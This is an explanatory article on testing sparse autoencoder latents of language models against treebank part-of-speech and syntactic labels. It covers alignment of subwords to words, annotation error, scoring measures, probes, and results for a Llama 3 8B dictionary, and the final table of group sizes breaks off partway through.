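# Part-of-speech and syntactic annotations as ground truth for dictionary latents

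## What dictionary latents and treebank labels are

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a language model into thousands of units called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing, such as a topic, a spelling or a grammatical category. A treebank is a collection of text in which linguists have labelled every word with its part of speech and its place in the sentence structure. Researchers can use these labels to test that hope for grammatical categories. For example, a latent that stands for "noun" should be active on the words labelled as nouns and inactive on the rest.

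Parts of speech have clearer boundaries than many other things a latent might represent. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) chose them as a test case because the tags are discrete, linguistically interpretable and independently annotated.

### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama 3 8B, the openly available model that Bondielli and colleagues studied, this vector has 4,096 entries. Individual units inside a network are hard to interpret because many of them respond in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed explanation,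 superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions can contain only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a model may benefit from representing far more concepts than that. It can do so by giving them directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, so superposition is useful only if few of the concepts are present on any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo this packing. In the notation of Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an encoder turns the activation vector **x** of a token into a much longer vector **f** of latents, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it:

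$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each row of $W_{enc}$ belongs to one latent. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by that row, adds a constant, and applies the function σ. In the simplest case, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Every latent therefore has an activation of zero or more on every token. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by that latent's activation. The latents and their directions together form the dictionary. Bondielli and colleagues used a dictionary with 131,072 latents, 32 for every entry of the activation vector.

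Training adjusts the weights to make two quantities small at once:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term grows when the reconstruction is poor, and the right-hand term grows when latents are active. λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and low activity. The decoder directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and build sparsity into σ. For instance, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

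Superposition gives a reason to expect this penalty to produce latents with one meaning each. Suppose the activation vector at the word "host" is a sum of a few directions: one for nouns, one for the singular, one for subjects, and some for what the word means. A dictionary with a latent for each of these could then rebuild the vector accurately with very little activity. Cunningham and colleagues cite theoretical results and experiments in which this kind of training recovers the directions that generated the data. It is still a hypothesis that a real language model's activations are sums of this kind. The training objective includes no measure of meaning or grammar, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, call it only a substitute for the true goal of finding meaningful units.

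Much of this literature calls the units "features". Linguists already use that word for properties such as number and tense, which treebanks also record, so "latent" is less ambiguous.

### Treebanks and their labels

The most widely shared set of labels comes from Universal Dependencies (UD), a community project that annotates many languages under one scheme. Its *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages as of November 2025. The scheme has 17 part-of-speech tags. Six cover open classes, which readily gain new words: nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections. Eight cover closed classes, which are small and fairly fixed: determiners, pronouns, adpositions (prepositions and similar words), auxiliaries, numerals, particles, and coordinating and subordinating conjunctions. The other three cover punctuation, symbols and leftovers such as foreign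 words.

Older English corpora use finer-grained tags than UD. The Brown Corpus has 87 simple tags. The Penn Treebank, a corpus of over 4.5 million words begun in 1989, has 36, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who described its construction in 1993, reduced the number by dropping distinctions that a user could recover from the word itself or from the sentence structure. For example, Brown has a special tag for "is", while Penn gives "is" the same tag as "sings". UD uses coarse tags and records details such as number and tense separately, as morphological features.

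Besides a tag for each word, a treebank gives each sentence a tree that shows how its words are related. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory behind the tree. Every word except one, the root, depends on another word in the sentence, called its head, and the link between them is labelled with one of 37 grammatical relations. The root is usually the main verb. A word's syntactic depth is the number of links between it and the root.

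Here is a sentence annotated in this way: "The guests drink after the host pours a drink." The table omits the full stop and adds the Penn tags for comparison.

| Word | UD tag | Penn tag | Head | Relation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | DET | DT | guests | det | 2 |
| guests | NOUN | NNS | drink (verb) | nsubj | 1 |
| drink | VERB | VBP | none | root | 0 |
| after | SCONJ | IN | pours | mark | 2 |
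| the | DET | DT | host | det | 3 |
| host | NOUN | NN | pours | nsubj | 2 |
| pours | VERB | VBZ | drink (verb) | advcl | 1 |
| a | DET | DT | drink (noun) | det | 3 |
| drink | NOUN | NN | pours | obj | 2 |

The relation *det* attaches a determiner to its noun, *nsubj* a subject to its verb, and *obj* an object to its verb. The clause "after the host pours a drink" modifies the verb "drink" as an adverbial clause (*advcl*), so "pours" depends on the verb "drink". The conjunction "after" depends on "pours" as a marker of subordination (*mark*). The Universal Dependencies guideline for *mark* includes an example of the same construction, "fighting after insurgents attacked", where "after" depends on "attacked". The word "a" has a depth of three because it depends on the noun "drink", which depends on "pours", which depends on the verb "drink".

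Tag, relation and depth are separate pieces of information. "Guests", "host" and the final "drink" are all nouns, but the first two are subjects at different depths and the third is an object. A latent's activation could depend on any one of these properties and not the others, or only on particular words. Spelling alone does not determine the tag here, since "drink" occurs once as a verb and once as a noun, and "after" would be a preposition in "after dinner".

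Some grammatical categories are awkward for a sparse dictionary because they cover so many words. In the table, three of the nine words are nouns and three are determiners. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and a latent that covered all nouns would probably exceed that threshold in most English text. It would also increase the penalty in the training objective at every noun. Only a comparison with labelled text can show whether a dictionary keeps such a latent or splits nouns among many narrower ones.

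### What the labels add to a latent's strongest examples

Most latents get their names without any labelled text. A researcher or a language model reads passages on which the latent is active, often only those where it is most active, and describes what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues automated this and added a check. A language model writes the description and then uses it to predict the latent's activation on other passages, and the latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activation. One of the first five latents in a dictionary for an early layer was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which sounds like a latent for verbs, but it scored −0.11, so the description was slightly worse than no guide at all. The latent may respond to some narrow group of verbs or have nothing to do with verbs. Counting how often it is active on each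 part of speech in tagged text could distinguish these possibilities, which the score cannot do.

Even a good description of a latent can be incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active mostly on apostrophes, especially at higher activations. It stays at zero on some apostrophes, and two other latents respond to apostrophes in different contexts, one in words like "we'll" and the other in words like "don't". Some of the first latent's weaker activations also fall on other punctuation. Anyone reading only its strongest examples would call it the apostrophe latent and miss both the apostrophes it skips and the other punctuation, because a list of strongest examples never includes tokens on which the latent is inactive and seldom includes those on which it is weakly active.

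With a treebank, one can count the nouns that a latent misses as well as the non-nouns on which it fires. UD assumes that every word can take one of its 17 tags, so the labels identify non-nouns as definitely as nouns. Bondielli and colleagues used GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens that contains all 17 tags and covers academic prose, legal text, news, social media and other genres. They conclude that claims about individual latents should be tested against a full set of categories, and that top examples alone are too weak a basis for such claims.

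The labels also have the advantage of coming from people who had never seen the dictionary. Makelov and colleagues note that, judged by fit alone, the best description of any latent is the set of inputs on which it is active. Someone who writes a description after studying the examples can drift towards that by adding exceptions and qualifications until the description fits but explains nothing. The GUM annotators could not have adjusted the category "noun" in this way, because they had no latent to fit it to.

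### Two senses of "ground truth"

Work on sparse autoencoders uses "ground truth" to mean two different things. Cunningham and colleagues use it for the directions inside the network that correspond to the model's own concepts, which a good dictionary would recover. Nobody has a list of these directions for a real language model. Makelov and colleagues see this lack as the key obstacle in evaluating dictionaries, because finding the true directions is the reason for training one.

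In a comparison with a treebank, the ground truth is the gold label, which human annotators made or corrected. Anyone can look up the label, but whether it is correct depends on the annotation scheme, and schemes differ.

The word "after" in the example sentence is a subordinating conjunction in UD. Penn tags it IN, a label that also covers prepositions. A latent that responded to both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions would therefore match one Penn tag but two UD tags. Some disagreements arise because the corpora follow opposite principles. Marcus and colleagues encoded a word's syntactic function in its Penn tag wherever they could, so "one" in "the one" counts as a noun, while the Brown Corpus calls it a cardinal number regardless of its role. UD tends to tag a word by its regular behaviour, so "healthy" is still an adjective in "the healthy". De Marneffe and colleagues reason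 that a tag wholly predictable from syntactic function would be uninformative. How far a latent appears to respond to context can therefore depend on which corpus supplies the labels.

Trees leave more room for choice than tags. UD makes content words the heads and attaches function words to them. If a scheme made "after" the head of its clause and changed nothing else, "after" would move up to depth 1, "pours" would move down to depth 2, and the four words beneath "pours" would each move down a level, changing six of the nine depths. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) scored the trees that it extracted from language models against both UD and SUD, a variant of UD that makes function words the heads. Schemes also differ in which relations they use. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) used dependency trees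 that were converted from the Penn Treebank and contain 42 relations, five more than UD has.

Some cases are borderline even within a single scheme. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of the Swedish verb for "began", which behaves partly like an auxiliary and partly like a main verb. Annotators have to make what they call "a somewhat arbitrary choice", which decides which word heads the sentence. Annotators also make mistakes. At the start of the Penn project, Marcus and colleagues had four linguistically trained people tag the same texts. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when they tagged from scratch and on 4.1% when they corrected an automatic tagger's output. These figures are old and come from a small experiment, so they give only a rough idea of the noise. In GUM, errors could also enter during conversion. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*,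 people assigned the part-of-speech tags by hand in another scheme and software converted them, while the relations were annotated by hand directly in UD. A latent that tracked a category perfectly would therefore still disagree with the gold labels on some tokens.

Better annotation would not resolve a bigger uncertainty, which is whether the model uses linguists' categories at all. A language model learns to predict text, and that task does not require it to have a unit for subordinating conjunctions. It may sort words more finely than linguists do, or by distinctions that no annotation scheme makes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests, which rely on attributes chosen by people, can overlook a useful dictionary that divides things differently. So when no latent matches a label, the dictionary may have missed a category that the model has, or the model may never have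 had that category.

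## How a latent is scored against an annotated corpus

To score a latent against a treebank, a researcher runs the annotated text through the language model, records the words on which the latent is active, and compares them with the labels. The choices made at each step can change which latent looks like the best match for a category.

### Aligning subwords with words

Treebank annotators label whole words, but a language model may split an uncommon word into two or more subwords, each with its own activation vector. Bondielli and colleagues match subwords to words by character position. They assign every subword that overlaps a word to that word, and take the word's latent activations from the leftmost one. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), a study of how a dictionary's limited size distorts its latents, used the last subword instead.

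Bondielli and colleagues chose the leftmost subword because a word's identity first becomes available to the model there, and they decided against averaging over all the subwords because the later ones might dilute the signal. But Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so its activations at the first subword can't reflect the rest of the word. Suppose a tokenizer splits "modernity" into "modern" and "ity". The text up to "modern" suggests an adjective. A latent for adjectives that is active there would count as wrong, because the gold label is noun and the suffix that makes the word a noun doesn't affect the score.

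Taking a latent's activation at the last subword ensures that the model has read the whole word, but it misses any latent that was active only on the earlier subwords. It also makes spelling easy to mistake for grammar. The ending "ity" occurs almost only in nouns, so a latent that responds to those three letters would look like a latent for nouns.

Sometimes one subword overlaps two words. UD splits "don't" into the auxiliary "do" and the particle "n't". If a tokenizer splits it into "don" and "'t", the leftmost subword that overlaps "n't" is "don", which is also the subword for "do". The two words then have the same activations but different tags, so no latent can match both labels. Taking the last overlapping subword instead would give each word a different one.

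The choice of alignment rule makes no difference for words that are a single token. Frequent words are mostly single tokens, and nearly all closed-class words are frequent. The choice therefore mainly affects nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it could account for part of any difference between open and closed classes. Neither study reports how its results would change under the other rule.

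A researcher who feeds the model one short sentence at a time could mistake latents that respond to the start of the input for pronoun latents. Bondielli and colleagues noticed that some latents were active on the opening pronoun of test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". When they put "1." in front of the sentence, those latents became active on the numeral instead.

### Choosing the labels

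Gold labels exist only for text that someone has annotated, so researchers use an automatic tagger for other text. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) tests how well its dictionaries capture topic, context and grammar. This required text with known topics, so the paper uses exam questions sorted by subject. It gets part-of-speech tags from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library.

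Automatic tags add the tagger's errors to the comparison. Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* reports that good taggers of around 2010 labelled slightly over 97% of tokens correctly. That figure is easy to reach because it counts punctuation and unambiguous words, and the same taggers got only about 56% of sentences entirely right. Accuracy also dropped markedly on text that differed from the training text in topic, period or style.

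Taggers of this kind make many of their errors because they rely heavily on the word itself. Manning gives the example of "slash", which occurred several times in the training text, always as a verb. The tagger then mislabeled it in a phrase where it was clearly a noun. A latent that followed each word's usual part of speech would tend to make the same mistakes, and they would be counted as correct if the labels came from a tagger. Gold labels are therefore especially valuable for words whose category depends on context.

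A researcher must also decide how finely to divide the categories. The Penn tagset has six tags for verb forms. A latent active on every verb would have low precision against each of the six, while one active only on past-tense verbs would have low recall against a single merged verb tag.

Merging tags also involves decisions that are easy to overlook. Sun and colleagues reduced the Brown Corpus tags to about twenty groups and compared them with latents on 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens). They gave the forms of "be", "have" and "do" their own groups, so "has" does not count as a verb even in "she has a dog". They grouped interjections with nouns. They then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one broad category called "meaningful words".

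Chanin and colleagues kept only seven Penn tags: prepositions and subordinating conjunctions (which share a tag), determiners, coordinating conjunctions, plural nouns, personal pronouns, possessive endings, and the word "to". They wanted very general concepts, but this list has no verbs, adjectives or singular nouns. The last tag covers every use of "to" and no other word, so a latent that responded only to that spelling would match the tag perfectly without representing any grammar.

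### Errors in gold labels

The disagreement rates from the start of the Penn project are among the few measurements of human consistency. Manning adds that the disagreement rate between annotators correcting a tagger's output falls from 4.1% to 3.5% when one difficult text is excluded. He also reports that early releases of the treebank came with an estimated tag error rate of about 3%. He suspects that some of the agreement came from both annotators accepting the tagger's conventions. Bondielli and colleagues give no comparable rate for GUM.

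Manning also examined 100 cases in which a tagger disagreed with the Penn labels. He judged the gold label plainly wrong in 15.5% of them (the half arises because he split unclear cases between two classes). In another 28%, the guidelines did not cover the case and annotators had been inconsistent, and a further 12% had no clear answer. In over half of the cases, the disagreement was therefore not simply the tagger's fault. Elsewhere in the treebank, he found "places" mislabeled as a plural noun in a clause about the value that a company "places on its bid". A latent for verbs that was active on this word would be correct but would count as an error in the score.

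Errors at this rate have little effect on scores for common categories. Suppose a latent is active on exactly the true verbs in a text. If annotators mislabelled 3% of the verbs and gave the verb tag to an equal number of other words, the latent would still be active on 97% of the words labelled as verbs, and 97% of its activity would fall on such words. Scores for rare categories are more sensitive to errors. In the GUM training text, 281 of 177,410 tokens carry the tag for symbols. If annotators wrongly gave that tag to just 0.1% of the tokens, those errors would account for 177 of the 281, well over half.

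Scattered errors lower every latent's score by a similar amount, but systematic ones can change the ranking. Some of Penn's labels are too inconsistent for any latent to match reliably. Penn labels expressions like "the '30s" as numbers about as often as plural nouns. Manning also cites an earlier finding that the tags for common words like "about" vary so much that the annotator's name is one of the best predictors of the tag.

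Dickinson and Meurers, in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation*, looked for such errors by finding sequences of words that recur in the Wall Street Journal part of Penn with different tags. Dickinson, in *An Investigation into Improving Part-of-Speech Tagging*, checked disagreements between a tagger and the gold labels by hand and found that annotation errors had a large effect on reported accuracy. The same check would work for a latent. If a verb latent is active on 30 words that are not tagged as verbs, someone can read all 30 to see whether the tags are wrong.

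### From activations to counts

After alignment, each word has a label and an activation for every latent. The usual next step is to reduce each activation to a yes or no. Bondielli et al. and Makelov et al. count a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. Counting words by whether they have a given label and whether the latent is active produces a two-by-two table.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 1,100 are verbs. Latent A is active on 450 tokens, 420 of them verbs. Latent B is active on 3,000 tokens, 1,045 of them verbs.

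| | Verb | Not a verb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| A inactive | 680 | 8,870 | 9,550 |
| B active | 1,045 | 1,955 | 3,000 |
| B inactive | 55 | 6,945 | 7,000 |

Latent A is active almost only on verbs, but it is inactive on most verbs. Latent B is active on almost every verb, but also on nearly 2,000 other words. Which one counts as "the verb latent" depends on which of the common measures is used.

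| Measure | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Recall | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| AUC, predicting the tag from firing | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| AUC, predicting firing from the tag | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | 0.50 |

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a latent's active tokens that have the label, which is 420/450 for latent A. Recall is the share of the labelled tokens on which the latent is active, or 420/1,100. F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean. Writing TP for true positives (verbs on which the latent is active), FP for false positives (other words on which it is active) and FN for false negatives (verbs on which it is inactive), the formula is:

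$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

For latent A this is 840/1,550, or 0.54. For latent B it is 2,090/4,100, or 0.51. To name a latent, Makelov and colleagues compute F1 for every candidate label and keep the one with the highest score.

The fourth cell of the table, the non-verbs on which the latent is inactive, does not appear in the formula. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, criticises F1 for this, because the number of true negatives can vary without affecting the score. He also objects that precision, recall and F1 do not account for chance. A latent active on a random 30% of tokens would have a recall of about 0.30 for any category and a precision of about 0.11 for verbs, because 11% of the tokens are verbs.

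F1 also depends on how common the category is in the text. Suppose both latents respond to verbs and non-verbs at the same rates as before, but 2,200 of the 10,000 tokens are verbs. A's F1 rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, while B's rises from 0.51 to 0.70. This reverses their order, so a ranking by F1 on legal text might not hold for fiction.

Plain accuracy is even less useful. Latent A matches the label on 93% of tokens and latent B on 80%, but a latent that never activated would match on 89%, because most tokens are not verbs.

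The score also depends on the cut-off at zero, which counts even weak activations as active. Suppose that 900 of the 1,200 tokens with B's highest activations are verbs. If only those 1,200 tokens counted as active, B's precision would rise to 0.75, its recall would fall to 0.82, and its F1 would be 0.78. B would then be a fairly good verb latent whose score had been lowered by weak activations on other words. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent is also at zero whenever enough others have larger activations, even if the activation vector points partly in its direction. For a similar reason, Sun and colleagues measured how far the vector pointed along a latent's direction when they looked for latents that track position in a text. For parts of speech, they used only whether the latent was active.

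### Two directions of prediction

AUC stands for the area under a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a predictor catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as its threshold varies. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A yes-or-no predictor has only one threshold, and Powers shows that the area then reduces to a simple average:

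$$AUC = \frac{\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate}}{2}$$

When the latent's activity is used to predict the tag, verbs are the positive cases. Latent B is active on 95% of verbs and inactive on 78% of other words, so its AUC is 0.87. Latent A is active on only 38% of verbs but inactive on 99.7% of other words, so its AUC is 0.69.

Sun and colleagues did the reverse and used the tag to predict whether the latent is active, so the positive cases are the tokens on which it is active. For latent A, 93% of these are verbs, and 93% of the tokens on which it is inactive are not verbs, so the AUC is 0.93. For latent B, the corresponding shares are 35% and 99%, and the AUC is 0.67. Sun and colleagues classified a latent as one for meaningful words if its AUC was above 0.75. If the same cut-off were applied to verbs, A would count as a verb latent and B would not.

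Their choice suits their question, because they started with dense latents and wanted to know what explains when each one is active. Someone looking for a latent that detects verbs starts with the part of speech instead and needs the other direction.

The direction they chose also limits the scores of narrow categories. The AUC can exceed 0.75 only if more than half of the latent's active tokens belong to the category, since the other share in the average is at most 1. Even if latent B were active on all 1,100 verbs, its AUC would be only 0.68, because verbs would make up little more than a third of its 3,000 active tokens. Dense latents are active on many tokens, so small categories are unlikely to explain them. This may be one reason why Sun and colleagues found high scores only after merging tags into broader groups, though a latent could also respond to the broader group itself.

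Powers calls the recall minus the false alarm rate "informedness", which equals twice the AUC for predicting the tag, minus one. He calls the equivalent for predicting activity from the tag "markedness", and shows that the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness. This correlation is 0.57 for latent A and 0.50 for latent B, so a researcher who wanted one number covering both directions would narrowly choose A. But the two latents fail in such different ways that precision and recall together are more informative than any single number.

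A's low recall may also mean that "verb" is the wrong label for it. If all 420 of its verbs were in the past tense, and the text had 450 past-tense verbs, A's precision and recall for past-tense verbs would both be 0.93, and "past-tense verb" would be the better label.

### Probes and coverage

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the label, and a k-sparse probe may use only k latents. With k = 1, the probe uses the single latent that best separates a category from the rest. Chanin and colleagues used k = 1 for their seven tags, while Bhalla and colleagues used k = 1, 5, 10 and 20. A large gain between k = 1 and k = 5 suggests that several latents share the information about a category, so a good score at k = 20 is not evidence that any one latent matches the label.

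The balance of verbs and non-verbs in a probe's training data affects which latent does best. On the 10,000 tokens of the example, a probe whose only input was whether latent B was active would always predict "not a verb", because most of the tokens that activate B are not verbs. It would be right 89% of the time but find no verbs. If verbs and non-verbs had equal total weight, the same probe would predict "verb" whenever B was active, and its accuracy would equal B's AUC of 0.87. Bondielli and colleagues weighted the classes equally for the probes that separate one tag from all others.

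The method of picking the k latents also matters. Bhalla and colleagues compared each latent's mean activation on positive and negative examples. A plain comparison of means can favor a latent just because its activations are larger. Suppose A's activation is typically 10 when it is active and B's is typically 2. The difference in means between verbs and other words is then about 3.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so the comparison would select A, even though B separates the two groups better.

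Bondielli and colleagues instead trained each probe on all 130,246 latents that were active at least once in the treebank. They added a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero, then ranked the latents by positive weight. When two latents are usually active together, such a penalty may keep one and drop the other, so a latent with a low rank may still be related to the tag.

They used this ranking to compute coverage, the share of a tag's tokens on which at least one of the top k latents is active, however weakly. The size of a tag's group is the smallest k for which coverage reaches 95%.

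For a single latent, coverage is the same as recall and has the same weakness. Latent B reaches 95% on its own, even though it is also active on 1,955 other words. Adding latents to a group never lowers its coverage, so a group of unrelated latents can have high coverage. Nine latents that were each active on a random 30% of tokens would together cover about 96% of any category. The latents that Bondielli and colleagues selected are not random, but on their constructed test sentences the groups still had an average recall of 0.94 and a precision of only 0.19.

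For this reason they also recorded how often each tag's group was active on the tokens of every other tag. Their distinctiveness score is the share of a tag's tokens on which its own group is active, divided by the sum of the shares of those tokens on which each of the 17 groups is active. A score of 1 would mean no other group was ever active on those tokens. If every group were equally active on them, the score would be 1/17, or about 0.06.

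### Why the best latent needs fresh text

A dictionary may have over 100,000 latents, and the best of so many will score well partly by luck. Suppose that 100,000 latents are each active on just three of the 10,000 tokens, at random. The chance that all three are verbs is 0.11³, or about 0.0013, so around 130 of these meaningless latents would have a precision of 1. In the direction that Sun and colleagues used, their AUC would be 0.945, which is higher than latent A's. Their F1 would be close to zero, because their recall is close to zero. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only dense latents, each of which is active on thousands of tokens.

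Rare tags cause similar trouble for recall. If a tag had only 20 tokens in the text, and each of the 100,000 latents were active on a random tenth of all tokens, a typical latent would be active on two of the 20. About six latents would be active on nine or more, and their AUC for predicting the tag would be at least 0.67, close to latent A's AUC for verbs.

The remedy is to choose the latent on one part of the corpus and score it on another. A latent that scored well by chance on the first part will usually score near chance on the second, while one that responds to verbs will keep most of its score. Bondielli and colleagues selected their groups on the training part of GUM and checked them on the test part. For the probes, they used fivefold cross-validation, which divides the training text into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. Bhalla and colleagues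 also chose the latents for their probes on training data.

The best F1 also rises by chance as a researcher tries more combinations of labels. Makelov and colleagues matched latents with names in a set of test sentences, and they considered unions of up to 10 names as possible interpretations, or up to 30 for dictionaries trained on general text. Scoring the chosen combination on fresh text again guards against mistaking luck for a good match.

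Testing on fresh text does not reveal a coincidence that holds in both parts of the corpus. For example, a latent for the word "the" will match determiners just as well in the test part. Detecting such a coincidence requires a different control, in which the labels no longer follow grammar.

### One-to-one and many-to-one matching

With 17 tags and over 100,000 latents, a researcher also needs a rule for matching latents to tags. Researchers on unsupervised part-of-speech induction faced this problem earlier, because their programs sort words into clusters without seeing any tags, and someone then has to decide which tag each cluster stands for. *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* (Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman, 2010) compared seven such programs and several ways of scoring them on the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, with 45 tags.

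Many-to-one matching gives each cluster the tag most common among its tokens, and several clusters may share a tag. The score is the share of tokens tagged correctly. It rises with the number of clusters, reaching almost 85% for one program with 200 clusters. A program that gave every token its own cluster would score 100% without having learned anything.

One-to-one matching allows at most one cluster per tag, and any leftover clusters add nothing to the score. Extra clusters therefore eventually lower the score, and putting each token in its own cluster gives 0.01%. The highest score came at around 25 to 30 clusters rather than at 45.

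Christodoulopoulos and colleagues also tested many-to-one matching with tags assigned on one half of the corpus and scored on the other. This removes pure memorisation, and the score in the extreme case falls from 100% to zero because no cluster in the second half appeared in the first. But with up to 200 clusters, the scores were almost the same as without the split, so scoring on held-out text leaves nearly all of the advantage of having many clusters.

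If each grammatical category has its own latent, as hoped, the two should match one to one, but much of the work on latents uses looser matching rules. Makelov and colleagues give every latent its best label, so many latents can share a label. A probe with k = 1 finds the best latent for each tag separately, so the same latent can be the best for two tags. The groups that Bondielli and colleagues selected are looser still, since a tag can have many latents and a latent can belong to several tags. A dictionary can score well under such rules even if no part of speech has its own latent.

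The rule can also change what a latent appears to represent. Suppose 1,100 of the 1,955 other words on which latent B is active are nouns. Noun would then be the most common tag among its active tokens, so many-to-one matching by majority would label it a noun latent, but a search for the best verb latent by AUC could still select it.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes needs particular care because a larger dictionary can have more latents for individual words, each of which fits some tag well. Its many-to-one score could therefore rise even if it represents grammar no better, much as the clustering programs' scores rose with the number of clusters.

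For comparing different numbers of clusters, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues recommend V-measure, which requires no matching at all. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. With T for the tags and C for the clusters, it combines two quantities:

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(T \mid C)}{H(T)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid T)}{H(C)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h + c}$$

Homogeneity, h, is high when a word's cluster nearly determines its tag, and completeness, c, is high when the tag nearly determines the cluster. They are analogous to precision and recall, respectively. V-measure was fairly stable as the number of clusters changed, though it was still 35% when each token had its own cluster.

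Applying it to a dictionary is not straightforward, because each token belongs to exactly one cluster but activates many latents. If each token were assigned only to its most active latent, a latent for nouns could be active on every noun in the corpus and still receive no tokens, because the latents for the nouns' meanings were always slightly stronger.

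## How part-of-speech tags map onto latents

Bondielli and colleagues compared a dictionary for Llama 3 8B with all 17 UD tags and found no one-to-one match. A few hundred latents are enough to predict the tag of most words. But each tag depends on a group of latents (four for coordinating conjunctions and 81 for adjectives, for example), and these groups are often active on words with other tags.

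Earlier work had found similarly imperfect matches for neurons, the units of the language model itself. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained k-sparse probes on the neurons of seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested over 100 properties of text, including 16 part-of-speech tags, and were surprised that the number of neurons needed to predict part of speech hardly changed with model size. In the largest model, two neurons followed grammatical patterns that differed from the labels used to find them. One, found by probing for verbs, was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or on past participles in certain roles. The other, found by probing for passive verbs, was active on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in clauses that modify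 a noun.

### From probes to groups of latents

The dictionary that Bondielli and colleagues tested belongs to EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, a set of sparse autoencoders for different layers of Llama 3 8B. Their main results are for layer 30, near the model's output. Their probe for each tag is a logistic regression. It multiplies the activation $f_i$ of each latent by a weight $\beta_i$, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

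$$P(\text{tag}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i \beta_i f_i)}}$$

A latent with a positive weight makes the tag more likely, and one with a negative weight makes it less likely. The penalty on the weights set most of them to zero, but the noun probe still used 10,043 latents, the adjective probe 8,877, and the coordinating conjunction probe 645. Some of this variation may reflect the amount of data, because the training text has five times as many nouns as coordinating conjunctions. But punctuation marks are almost as common as nouns, and their probe used only 2,129 latents.

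For a few tags, one latent has a much larger weight than the rest. The top weight is about 5.5 for determiners and for punctuation, 4.3 for coordinating conjunctions, 2.7 for pronouns and 2.2 for verbs. For adjectives, proper nouns and adverbs, the largest weights are only 0.7 to 0.8, and no latent stands out. If any tags have their own latent, they are probably among those with one dominant weight.

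But a large weight is weak evidence that a latent matches a tag, because the latent's effect on the prediction is its weight multiplied by its activation. A latent that typically activates at 1 needs ten times the weight of one that typically activates at 10 to have the same effect. Precision and recall for the top latent alone would settle whether it matches the tag, but Bondielli and colleagues report them only for groups. Some of the top latents are also shared by several tags. One is among the ten strongest for auxiliaries, coordinating conjunctions and particles, and another for determiners, pronouns and punctuation.

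### How large the groups are

A tag's group contains just enough of its highest-weighted latents to reach 95% coverage. The paper gives each group's size as a percentage of the latents that the tag's probe used. The sizes in the table are counts calculated from these percentages, each of which fits only one whole number. The last column shows each group's coverage on GUM's test text.

| Tag | Class | Tokens in training text | Latents in group | Coverage on test text |
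|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | closed | 5,854 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Punctuation | other | 24,563 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Particle | closed | 4,314 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Determiner | closed | 14,307 | 11 | 0.98 |
| Numeral | closed | 3,368 | 12 | 0.99 |
| Adposition | closed | 16,655 | 16 | 0.98 |
| Subordinating conjunction | closed | 2,878 | 17 | 0.98 |
| Pronoun | closed | 15,197 | 20 | 0.97 |
| Symbol | other | 281 | 26 | 0.89 |
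| Auxiliary | closed | 9,682 | 28 | 0.95 |
| Noun | open | 29,289 | 34 | 0.95 |
| Interjection | open | 1,860 | 38 | 0.92 |
| Verb | open | 18,642 | 52 | 0.95 |
| Proper noun | open | 10,144 | 60 | 0.97 |
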